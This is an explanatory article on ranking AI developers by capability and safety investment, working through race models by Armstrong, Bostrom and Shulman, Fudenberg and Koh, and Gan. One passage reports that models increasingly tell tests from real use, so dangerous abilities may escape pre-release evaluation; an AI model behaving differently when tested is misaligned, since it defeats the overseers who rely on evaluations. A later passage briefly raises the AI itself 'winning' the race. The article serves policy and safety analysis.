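# Measuring the Relative Standing of AI Developers by Capability and Safety Investment

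## What a measure of relative standing is for

An AI developer's relative standing is its position compared with its rivals on a stated measure. Some rankings order companies by what their AI systems can do, and others by the care they take to keep those systems from doing harm. Economists, policy researchers and campaign groups have also tried to consider both, for companies and for states, because a developer that is ahead on one may be well behind on the other.

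xAI and Google were in roughly that position in July 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) lists the six developers that then had a model above 50 on the testing firm's Intelligence Index, a combined score over a range of tests. xAI, which appears there under the name SpaceXAI, had one at 54. Google is missing from the six, so its best model stood at 50 or lower. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out the same month. For that index, seven outside experts graded the safety practices of nine companies on a scale from 0 to 4.3. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, received 2.01, a C. xAI received 0.65, an F.

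xAI had the more capable model and Google had the better safety grade, so which was ahead depends on what one wants to know. Adding the scores together would require deciding how many index points equal one grade point, and no fact about either company determines that. The scores also describe slightly different times, because the Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, five weeks before xAI released the model that scored 54. By August 12, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked xAI's next model level with OpenAI's best and behind only Anthropic's. A developer can also lead in both capability and safety, as Anthropic did on the two lists in July.

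### The terms

Capability is what a developer's AI systems can do. In the race model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2013, capability means, more narrowly, how fast a team could build the winning system if it took no safety precautions.

Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power or time a developer spends to reduce the risks of its systems. Safety results are how safe those systems prove to be in tests. A developer can spend heavily on research that fails or very little on a fix that works, so the two need separate measurement. Published safety grades often measure neither one cleanly. Much of the Institute's index covers practices such as published safety plans and protection for whistleblowers, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions business readers that the scores do not certify how safely a given model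 performs in use. Results are also getting harder to measure. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

A composite measure is one number that combines several separately measured components. It does not have to combine capability with safety. The Intelligence Index is a composite of capability tests, and the safety index is a composite of 37 indicators of conduct. The two subjects do overlap slightly. In the June 2026 weights that Artificial Analysis (2026) published, 4 percent of the capability score comes from a test of how well a model avoids making things up.

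The lead is the difference in capability between the leading developer and the next. The safety gap is how far the most capable system exceeds the level that people can handle safely. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) tracks both quantities, as the "capability gap" and "distance above safety", in an economic model of two competing firms. If the leading firm's capability is 12, its rival's is 10 and the safe level is 9, then the lead is 2 and the safety gap is 3. If the rival catches up, the lead disappears but the safety gap stays at 3. If both firms instead pause until safety research raises the safe level to 12, the safety gap closes and the lead is still 2. Deliberately slowing down so that safety work can keep up is called pacing.

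### Three uses

People want a measure of AI developers' relative standing to predict who will build a decisive system first or who will cut safety, or to judge who is acting responsibly. Discussions of the AI race often conflate these purposes, and a number that suits one can be badly misleading for another.

A decisive system is one powerful enough to let its owner prevail over every rival. A forecast of who will build one first is about speed, and safety matters to it only through its effect on speed. In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, for instance, the winner is the team with the highest race score, meaning its capability minus its safety level. The forecast also assumes that the race will end. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that the race may have no end, and that companies may instead compete indefinitely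 to stay ahead. The forecaster would then have to choose a date and predict who will be ahead on it.

A developer's position in the race is part of the evidence for predicting whether it will cut safety under pressure. Askell and colleagues describe how a company that speeds up by spending less on safety improves its own expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut as well. They also cite work on open-ended research races suggesting that a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed the further ahead it is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a race game were more inclined to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. A measure for this purpose should therefore show the lead by itself, because a composite that blends it with past good conduct would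 hide the gap between developers that creates the temptation to cut safety.

Judging who is acting responsibly requires a standard of conduct, and reasonable people disagree about the standard. Askell and colleagues call a system responsibly developed if most people would find its risks tolerable and the evidence about those risks acceptable. By that test, capability earns a developer no credit. If anything, it raises the bar, because a developer with more dangerous systems has to do more before the remaining risk is tolerable. A safety budget that is enough for one company may therefore be too small for another. The Institute's index is a measure of this kind, since it assesses "how responsibly" companies develop and deploy AI. Mistral, the French company that came last, told AFP that the framework does not suit its approach of releasing models for anyone to download and modify, according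 to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral has an obvious interest in saying so, but a forecast of who arrives first is not open to that kind of objection, because events will eventually prove it right or wrong.

### What safety costs, and when it pays

Safety work and capability work can draw on the same chips, staff and months. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives the chips a simple form. A laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers (a share *i*), capability research (*x*) and safety research (*s*), and the shares add up to one:

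*i* + *x* + *s* = 1

At full speed, the laboratory in the model gives 50 percent to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. With this split, it needs 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

Suppose that one laboratory raises its safety share from 5 to 20 percent and takes the 15 points out of capability research, which falls to 35 percent. With Gan's settings, the time *T* in months follows from the research share *x*:

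2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(0.50/*x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

For *x* = 0.35 this gives about 20.1 months, a delay of two months, but the laboratory accumulates safety knowledge one and a half times as fast. Gan offers the settings as an illustration and does not estimate them for any real company. The delay is short partly because the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the laboratory does, so a slower laboratory does its later work with more chips.

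Compared with a rival that was identical and has changed nothing, this laboratory has dropped from a tie to second place in a forecast of who arrives first. The same 15 points of computing power would move it up in a ranking of responsible conduct. The change is ambiguous for predicting who will cut safety, because the laboratory has shown that it will give up computing power for safety, but it has also fallen behind, which makes cutting safety more tempting.

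The laboratory could instead have taken the chips from its customers. It would then have lost sales but still arrived after 18 months. (Gan's model leaves out how lost sales might affect the later budget for chips.) So safety research does not have to slow a laboratory down, even when it takes chips from other uses.

Staff and time raise the same problem. Askell and colleagues list data curation, system testing and research into social effects among the things a careful developer pays for, and they count a willingness to delay a release or abandon a project as part of responsible development. Some delays are involuntary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that a security breach forced the company to pause its model training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for deliberate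 delay. In a statement that appears in Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026), he argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if developers used it to advance alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend).

Companies would also do a good deal of safety work with no thought of the public interest, because customers want systems that do what they are supposed to do. Askell and colleagues set out the standard economic argument that buyers who prefer safer products, and can recognise them, will pay more for them, while a failure damages the seller's reputation and may bring lawsuits or regulation. Bengio and colleagues likewise warn that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow the adoption of AI. Safety work may even speed up development. The argument that racing companies underinvest in safety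 requires only that spending the same money elsewhere would speed it up more. And where later entrants can learn easily from the first, companies gain less from being first and so have less reason to cut corners.

The market argument is weakest in assuming that buyers can recognise a safer product. Askell and colleagues doubt they can, because outsiders have few ways to check how risky a complex model is. Buyers also have little reason to pay for protecting third parties. In a January 2026 essay, excerpted on Glenn Lockwood's website, Amodei similarly wrote that the science of steering models has "some commercial benefits", but that the intensity of the race will make it harder to focus on the risks from autonomous AI. A developer will do safety work that pays for itself whatever its rivals do, so competition affects only the rest of the safety budget. A measure that treats every dollar of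 safety spending as a loss of speed therefore overstates how much safety work slows a developer down.

### Who would use the number

A company needs to know whether it can slow down without falling behind. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes the choice as one between falling behind and losing control. The size of the company's lead matters more here than its overall rank. In the example above, a laboratory two months ahead of the next could do the extra safety research and still be level with its rival. At least one company has a rule based on this reasoning. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a commitment to delay a highly capable model as needed for safety, for as long as the company believes it has a significant lead. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the condition reflects a worry that a developer that slowed down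 alone would fall behind and less responsible ones could take the lead. A company deciding whether to slow down therefore has to know something about its rivals' precautions as well as their capability.

Governments compare their own country with its rivals. A government that found itself behind might put more money into its developers or use export controls to try to slow the other side, while one comfortably ahead might consider stricter rules at home. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. A ranking on capability alone could do harm by encouraging that reasoning. The safety gap would show officials how dangerous the leading system is no matter who owns it, which a capability ranking does not.

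An investor wants to know which company will win the market and whether that market will survive. Gan's model is close to this problem because, in it, a catastrophe at any one laboratory destroys what all of them have at stake. An investor who owns shares in a single developer gains when it moves faster and bears only part of the added danger. The risk that developers share should matter more to an investor who owns shares in all of them, because that investor gains little from a change in which one comes first.

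Campaigners use grades to put public pressure on companies. When the Institute released its 2026 index, its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported. The index also gives each company a list of things to do, and xAI's begins with building a substantial safety team. A score used this way should rise when a company does what the campaigners ask. That makes it less useful for forecasting, because a company can raise its score by publishing a safety plan without changing how it would act if a rival pulled ahead.

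## Capability minus safety as a measure of who wins

The race score is a team's capability minus its safety level. It comes from a mathematical model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first AI, assumed to be powerful enough to transform the world. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, published the model as a technical report, and a journal version followed in 2016. Safety lowers a team's score because precautions take time, so a careless developer can rank first.

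### The rules of the race

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. The AI works as intended with probability equal to the team's *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster that hurts every team equally.

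A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and every team gets 0 in a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, meaning how bad it thinks it is for a rival to win safely. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity and leave out teams that hate each other enough to prefer a disaster.

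Precautions slow a team down, but they also make winning more worthwhile. *Superintelligence 28*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, points out that the book's shorter account of the model leaves this benefit unclear. If precautions only slowed teams down, no team would take any, even without competition.

### What a unit of safety costs

Moving from no precautions to total safety always lowers a team's race score by one point. How much that point matters depends on *μ*, which works as an exchange rate between capability and safety. Suppose total safety would delay any team by six months. If the most capable possible team could finish a year before the least capable one, *μ* is 2, and the delay from total safety equals half that lead. If the most capable team could finish only three months earlier, *μ* is 0.5, and the least capable team could win by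 taking no precautions if the most capable team chose total safety.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes *μ* as the average difficulty of building the system relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. When *μ* is close to zero, skill hardly matters, and the only stable outcome is that nobody takes precautions. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little about *μ* because it depends mostly on the technology, but they suggest steering research towards approaches in which skipping precautions saves little time.

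Calculating race scores for real companies would require this exchange rate. It would have to come from evidence about how long particular precautions delay particular projects, since neither capability tests nor safety grades provide it. Gan's illustration uses the right kind of quantity, a two-month delay.

### How much safety the teams choose

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Teams could reach one gradually, each reducing its safety slightly in response to the others. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about one another.

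Suppose that no team knows any capability, including its own. This sounds odd, but Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the truth in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, or *es*, so the gain is *ε* × *es*/*μ*. The cost is *ε*/*n*, because the team might have won anyway and would now win with a riskier system. Gain and cost balance when

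*es*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

with *s* stopping at 1 if the formula goes higher. More teams or more enmity means less safety, and a higher *μ* means more.

If each team knows its own capability *x* but nobody else's, safety becomes a function *s*(*x*). A team wins if all its rivals are less capable, which has probability (*x*/*μ*)^(*n* − 1). A small cut in safety now moves a team further up the order than before, because abler rivals use part of their advantage to be safer and so their scores lie closer together. Writing *s*′ for the rate at which safety rises with capability, a cut of *ε* is as good as an increase in capability of *ε*/(1 − *s*′). Setting gain equal to cost and simplifying leaves

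*e*(*n* − 1)*s*(*x*) = *x*(1 − *s*′(*x*)), which gives *s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1)

again with a limit of 1. Weak teams gamble in this equilibrium, and strong teams are more careful because they expect to win anyway.

When every capability is public, only the lead matters. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can overtake only if its own safety is lower than *s* − lead. If it goes just below that level, it wins and gets a payoff of almost exactly *s* − lead. If it holds back, the leader wins and the runner-up gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It is indifferent between the two when

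*s* − lead = (1 − *e*)*s*, which gives *s* = lead/*e*

The leader chooses a safety level of lead/*e*, or total safety if the lead is at least as large as *e*. Any more safety would make it worthwhile for the runner-up to overtake, and any less would add risk for no benefit. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also gives the runner-up's safety, which is (1 − *e*) × lead/*e* when the lead is smaller than *e*. At those levels the two teams have identical race scores, and the leader wins the tie but would lose if it were even slightly safer.

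The most capable team wins in all three equilibria, so within the model, capability alone is enough to forecast the winner. The safety levels determine how likely the victory is to end in disaster. The race score forecasts the winner better than capability does only if something disturbs the equilibrium, for instance if a team misjudges its rivals or luck plays a part.

Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives the risk of disaster in each case:

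| What each team knows | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Average disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| No capability | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), or 0 if μ ≥ en |
| Its own capability x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), or (en − e + 1)^n/((n + 1)μ^n) if μ ≥ en − e + 1 |
| Every capability | lead/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), plus (μ − e)^(n + 1)/(e(n + 1)μ^n) if μ ≥ e |

### Why more information can raise the risk

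Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, a maximum possible capability of 2, and actual capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. If neither team knows its own or the other's capability, both choose total safety, and the more capable team wins with no risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, they choose safety levels of 0.75 and 0.6, and the more capable team still wins, but with a 25 percent risk of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the leader sees that its lead is only 0.3 and cuts its safety to 0.3, which raises the risk to 70 percent.

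Information can also make a race safer. If the weaker team's capability were 0.3, the lead would be 1.2, and a leader who knew this could choose total safety and still win. Without that knowledge, it would again have chosen a safety level of 0.75. With these settings, making capabilities public reduces the risk whenever the leader is more than twice as capable as its rival and increases it otherwise. When capabilities are drawn at random, the two cases are equally likely.

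The average risk still goes up. When no team knows any capability, the formula gives a safety level of 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so the risk is 0. When each knows its own, the average runs over the winner's capability *x*:

∫ from 0 to 2 of (1 − *x*/2)(*x*/2) d*x* = 1/3

When everything is public, it runs over the lead, written Δ here, and leads above 1 carry no risk:

∫ from 0 to 1 of (1 − Δ)(2 − Δ)/2 dΔ = 5/12

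The harm outweighs the benefit because a leader's safety cannot exceed 1, which means total safety. Any part of a lead beyond 1 adds no safety, while a small lead reduces safety by the full amount. The teams also do worse on average. Before they know who is ahead, each team's expected payoff is 0.5 with no information about capabilities, 0.33 if each will learn its own capability, and 0.29 if everything will become public.

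The formulas give the following risks for other settings:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When capability matters a great deal (*μ* = 10), public information is about seven times as dangerous as private information. Armstrong and colleagues explain that a team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak, which becomes very unlikely as *μ* grows. With public information, the winner is reckless whenever the top two teams are close in capability, which is much more common.

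In the row with an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* = 1, public information is safer than private. Armstrong and colleagues say in their summary that more knowledge means more danger, but they report in the text that public information can be safer when enmity and *μ* are both low. Their formulas imply that this happens for any enmity below 1 if *μ* is low enough. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, it happens when *μ* is below 5/3. A runner-up that does not much mind losing will often let a leader win if it can see the leader's capability, whereas a weak team that cannot see its rival's capability takes risks because it knows it is weak. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as either public or private information.

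Adding teams also raises the risk when capabilities are all unknown or all public. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams raises the risk at low *μ* but can lower it at high *μ*, since a larger field is less likely to consist entirely of weak teams. At an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent if *μ* is 1 and lowers it from 2.1 to 0.5 percent if *μ* is 6. Armstrong and colleagues generally favour mergers. According to Gan, more recent work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) similarly shows that splitting an industry into more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

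### Adding luck to the race

In the 2013 model the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace that rule with a probability. If two states have race scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0, each state is equally likely to win. A state that is 0.2 points ahead wins 73 percent of the time at *m* = 5 and 98 percent of the time at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the original one.

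The finding about information depends on decisiveness, *m*. In an example with an enmity of 0.9 and *μ* = 1.44, private information is riskier when *m* is below about 6, and public information is riskier above that. If luck matters a lot, cutting safety improves the odds of winning only slightly, so even close rivals keep most of their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end. On that view, a capability ranking could be helpful for years and then become dangerous.

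They illustrate both dangers with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles, and the United States quickly built its own because it wrongly believed it was far behind. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public information might have prevented this buildup. The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, showed the United States that a close rival was ahead, and a space race followed. The cases show that the mechanism is plausible, but they are weak evidence for the model because the researchers picked them as illustrations. The missile case is also mainly about building more weapons rather than skimping on safety.

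### What this implies for publishing a capability ranking

A public capability ranking moves developers part of the way from private to public information. A table of scores moves them further than an ordered list, because in the model the leader's safety depends on the size of the lead. Current rankings measure released models, not how fast a team could build the decisive system, and Fudenberg and Koh note that companies' internal capabilities are often private. A developer that studies a ranking may therefore still be unsure how close its rivals are.

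The model's warning is strongest for a race that is close, hostile and nearly over. If the scores show a wide lead, publishing them could calm the race. Whoever compiles a ranking cannot choose whether it will reveal a close race or a wide lead. Publishing only wide leads would not work for long, because developers would learn to treat silence as a sign of a close race.

The model also leaves out governments, customers and everyone else who is not racing, so it covers only the information's effect on the racers. Bostrom took a wider view in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) and judged that openness about capabilities has mixed effects. It might worsen the race, but it would also help society prepare and help governments see when they need to intervene. Bostrom was more worried about openness in code and scientific methods, which narrows developers' leads. If a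 leader needs six more months to make its system controllable, and rivals with the same code are close behind, the leader may be unable to take that time. Openness about safety techniques seemed plainly good to Bostrom, as long as it does not reveal too much else.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing more information where capability matters little and enmity is low, and keeping more secret otherwise. They concede that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and distrust could itself raise enmity. Bostrom mentions disclosing capabilities only to selected audiences. Giving detailed scores only to a regulator would preserve much of the benefit for oversight without revealing to the runner-up how little it needs to do to get ahead. The model is a reason to be careful about publishing exact margins in a close race, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from regulators.

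### How well the assumptions hold

Each team in the model chooses its level of safety once, without seeing what the others have chosen. Real developers can watch one another and change course. A company that can see its rival has stopped may be willing to stop too, as in the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Information about what rivals are doing can therefore have a different effect from information about capability, the only kind the 2013 model covers.

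The race also has a single winner. A loser with low enmity still gets most of the prize, but the model leaves out companies that share a market or repeatedly overtake each other. One objection, from an essay in Time, is that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, in which case rushing could be the losing move. The model allows for this, because a team that wins with no precautions gets nothing. But it can't represent a race in which the teams misjudge the danger, since every team in the model knows exactly how much risk it is taking.

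Another weak point of the 2013 model is its assumption that taking no precautions makes disaster certain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has governments choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If taking no precautions in the 2013 model also carried a 15 percent risk, the leader with a lead of 0.3 over a rival with an enmity of 1 would still choose a safety level of 0.3, but the chance of disaster would fall from 70 percent to 10.5 percent. The percentages in the tables are therefore useful for comparing conditions, but not as forecasts.

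In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in practice a losing developer may also test and release dangerous systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count for up to half of the total and find that the risk rises regardless of what the states know, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions and so takes fewer. *To regulate or not* (2019) and the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* instead place the risk on the unsafe developer alone. That may suit a product failure that ruins one company, but not a disaster that harms everyone.

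Subtracting safety from capability is itself open to question. In *Superintelligence 28*, Miles Brundage, who later wrote with Askell on responsible development, objects that safety and capability may support each other, especially if AI systems must work closely with people for long periods. A commenter there replies that the worrying cases are those where incentives do not already favour safety. Both can be right, since only some precautions can be taken without losing speed. If the first 0.4 of safety does not slow a team down, no team has a reason to go below 0.4, and a leader with a lead of 0.3 can choose 0.7, which lowers the risk from 70 to 30 percent.

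The equation for the leader's safety describes the runner-up's choice, so the enmity in it is the runner-up's. Assuming equal enmity hides this. If the rival's enmity is 0.5 instead of 1, a leader with a lead of 0.3 can double its safety to 0.6, whatever its own enmity. Two leaders with the same capability and lead may therefore behave very differently if their rivals differ in enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a related effect when states differ in how much they fear a disaster. A cautious state takes fewer precautions when its rival is careless than when its rival is also cautious.

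Models also differ on whether a large lead is always good for safety. In the 2013 model it is, because a runner-up with no hope of winning has no influence on the outcome. *Safety Not Guaranteed* looks at when states deploy a technology before they know how to limit its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the trailing state holds off on deployment unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in a 2021 model of this kind by Stafford and colleagues, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. So judging whether a large lead reduces risk also requires knowing how the trailing side would feel about losing, which capability rankings do not measure.

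### Lowering enmity by sharing the prize

Enmity is easier to change than *μ*. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects, and Bostrom adds that developers could own shares in one another. Bova and colleagues use the race model to study a more formal arrangement, the windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. A company that signs a windfall clause promises to give away a large part of any extremely large profits it makes from AI.

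Let *p* be the share that a winner gives away, and let *v* be how much the companies value a donated dollar compared with one that the winner keeps. The pledge multiplies enmity by

(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p* + *pv*)

because less of the prize depends on who wins. Take the two teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 again, with an enmity of 1 and *v* = 0.6. A pledge of 80 percent reduces their effective enmity to 0.29. The lead of 0.3 is now large enough for total safety. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.68 even though it gives most of the prize away, and the runner-up's rises from 0 to 0.48.

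In this example, the companies agree to the pledge after their capabilities have become public. Bova and colleagues find that companies often have a stronger incentive to sign then than before they know who is ahead, so learning the ranking would rarely make them regret an earlier promise. The exception is a leader already far enough ahead for total safety, which would give up profit without making the race any safer. For companies that sign before they know their capabilities, the pledge is most attractive when the race is most dangerous. With two companies, an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* = 2, they gain from pledging everything if they value donations at least about 60 percent as much as profits.

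The arrangement depends on everyone signing, and Bova and colleagues suggest that it should take effect only once all competitors have joined. It also depends on the winner keeping its word. They cite O'Keefe and colleagues' warning that a company with such a windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it. If its rivals expect that, their enmity does not decrease, and the leader remains under the same pressure to cut safety.

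## Models that separate the lead, the safety gap and the pace

In some later models, developers watch one another and can speed up, slow down or stop, whereas the teams in the 2013 model choose only once. Predicting what these developers do takes more than one number for each. Two firms with equal capability may both stop or both keep racing, depending on how far they have gone beyond what people can handle safely and how quickly safety research is catching up.

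### Racing and pacing

Fudenberg and Koh study two competing firms. Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) at every moment, and its capability is the total of its past progress. The safe level of capability rises at a constant speed *g*, slower than full speed. They write the lead as *G* and the safety gap as *D*.

There is no danger while *D* is zero or less. Once *D* is positive, a disaster may happen and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, *λ*, is the rate at which this happens, so a hazard of 5 percent a year means roughly a one-in-twenty chance of disaster over the next year. The hazard can jump when the leader crosses the safe level and can keep rising as the gap widens. A pause does not remove the danger immediately, because the leader's existing system stays above the safe level until safety research catches up.

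Before any disaster, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profits at the rate exp(*αA* − *βB*). Its own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms' profits rise when they advance at the same pace.

Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may go some way beyond the safe level and then pause until safety research or its rival catches up. Tied firms race up to the safe level and then advance at speed *g*, which keeps them at that level. If they are already above it, they pause, unless they are so far above it that waiting would be worse for them than the danger.

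### When pacing pays

Take two tied firms standing exactly at the safe level, and let the hazard be the same constant *λ* at any positive safety gap. Both firms discount future profits at rate *r*. If they pace forever, their profits grow at rate *g*(*α* − *β*) and they face no danger. If they race forever, their profits grow at the faster rate *α* − *β*, but the hazard acts like an extra discount rate. As a multiple of current yearly profit, the two futures are worth

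pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

racing: 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the first denominator is no larger than the second:

*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*) ≤ *r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*, which gives *λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

The discount rate cancels out. Pacing is worthwhile if the hazard the firms avoid is at least as large as the profit growth they give up.

For example, suppose a firm's own racing raises its profits by 20 percent a year (*α* = 0.2) and its rival's racing lowers them by 10 percent (*β* = 0.1). The discount rate is 30 percent, and the safe level rises at half of full speed. Pacing is then worth 4 years of current profit. Racing is worth 4.35 years if the hazard is 3 percent a year, but only 3.45 years if it is 9 percent. Pacing and racing are worth the same when the hazard is 5 percent.

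This calculation compares both firms pacing with both firms racing, and neither firm can make that choice for the other. A leader at the safe level might slow down for a while against a rival that races on regardless. It avoids the same hazard as before, but it gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)*α* instead of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because its rival is not slowing down too. Slowing down alone therefore pays only if the hazard is above 10 percent a year. The two cutoffs divide races into three kinds:

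| Hazard | In the example | Strategies that are stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 5 percent a year | Racing |
| From (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to (1 − *g*)*α* | 5 to 10 percent a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 10 percent a year | Pacing |

In the middle row, both firms would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to race. The payoff condition shows when pacing is worthwhile and can last, but even perfect measurements of capability and hazard could not predict whether firms will pace, because that depends on what each firm expects of the other. If the hazard changes with the safety gap, Fudenberg and Koh use the same cutoffs but replace *λ* with an effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.

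The example also shows why the lead and the safety gap need to be measured separately. If the hazard stays at 9 percent and both firms follow the pacing strategy, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that tied firms above the safe level will wait up to about 15 months for safety research to catch up, but will race if the wait would be longer. The lead is zero either way, so a capability ranking would not distinguish the two cases.

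A leader at the safe level slows down for a rival that is at most about 2.9 years of full-speed work behind. With a larger lead it races, because letting the rival catch up would lose it too much profit. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a larger lead always lets the leader be more careful.

Whether racing or pacing is stable also depends on the pace of safety research. With a hazard of 9 percent, only racing is stable if the safe level rises at less than 10 percent of full speed, and only pacing is stable if it rises at more than 55 percent of full speed. If the hazard instead starts at zero and grows in proportion to the gap, racing can remain stable even when the safe level rises almost at full speed.

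The model is of limited use for measuring safety investment because the safe level rises by itself and firms choose only their speed, not their safety spending. The firms also care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about the wider harm.

### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

In the model so far, each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where a firm sees its rival's system only when the rival deploys it, some time after building it. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing can then build a lead of (1 − *g*) times this delay before its rival notices. The rival may start racing in response, but the firm that switched first keeps its lead.

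When the hazard is between the two cutoffs, pacing therefore survives only if the delay is short enough. In the example, the longest tolerable delay is about six years at a hazard of 9 percent and ten and a half months at 6 percent. Pacing fails however short the delay is if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and it can survive any delay if the hazard is above the upper one. This version of the model assumes that a system becomes dangerous only when it is deployed, so it leaves out accidents with systems that a company uses internally.

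The 2013 model's result about the danger of revealing a close race does not apply in the same way here, because firms that make repeated choices can use the information to check that a rival is still holding back. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies, such as the testing organisation METR, could shorten the delay in getting this information. A measure meant to support pacing would need to cover unreleased systems and include the date of its information.

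### What makes laboratories hurry

Gan, whose model follows laboratories until their AI surpasses human scientists, breaks the hazard down further. At each moment it is

*λ* = (*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*)

The first term, *h*, is the danger of having a system of a given capability in use for another month. The second is the danger of training stronger systems whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge, *S*, reduces both. If 5 percent of computing power goes to safety research, a year of that research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36 percent of what it would have been.

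Slowing down gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level, but it also adds months of exposure at each level. Whether a slower pace is safer depends on which effect is larger. In Gan's model, if safety research produces no knowledge, slowing down only adds exposure, so the laboratories would not choose it and an industry-wide rule would not require it. A measure of pace therefore means little without evidence on how fast safety research is producing knowledge.

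Gan then asks why laboratories go as fast as they do. In the model, three identical laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and a 12-month head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. Competition rewards speed, and each laboratory counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, because a catastrophe would ruin all three.

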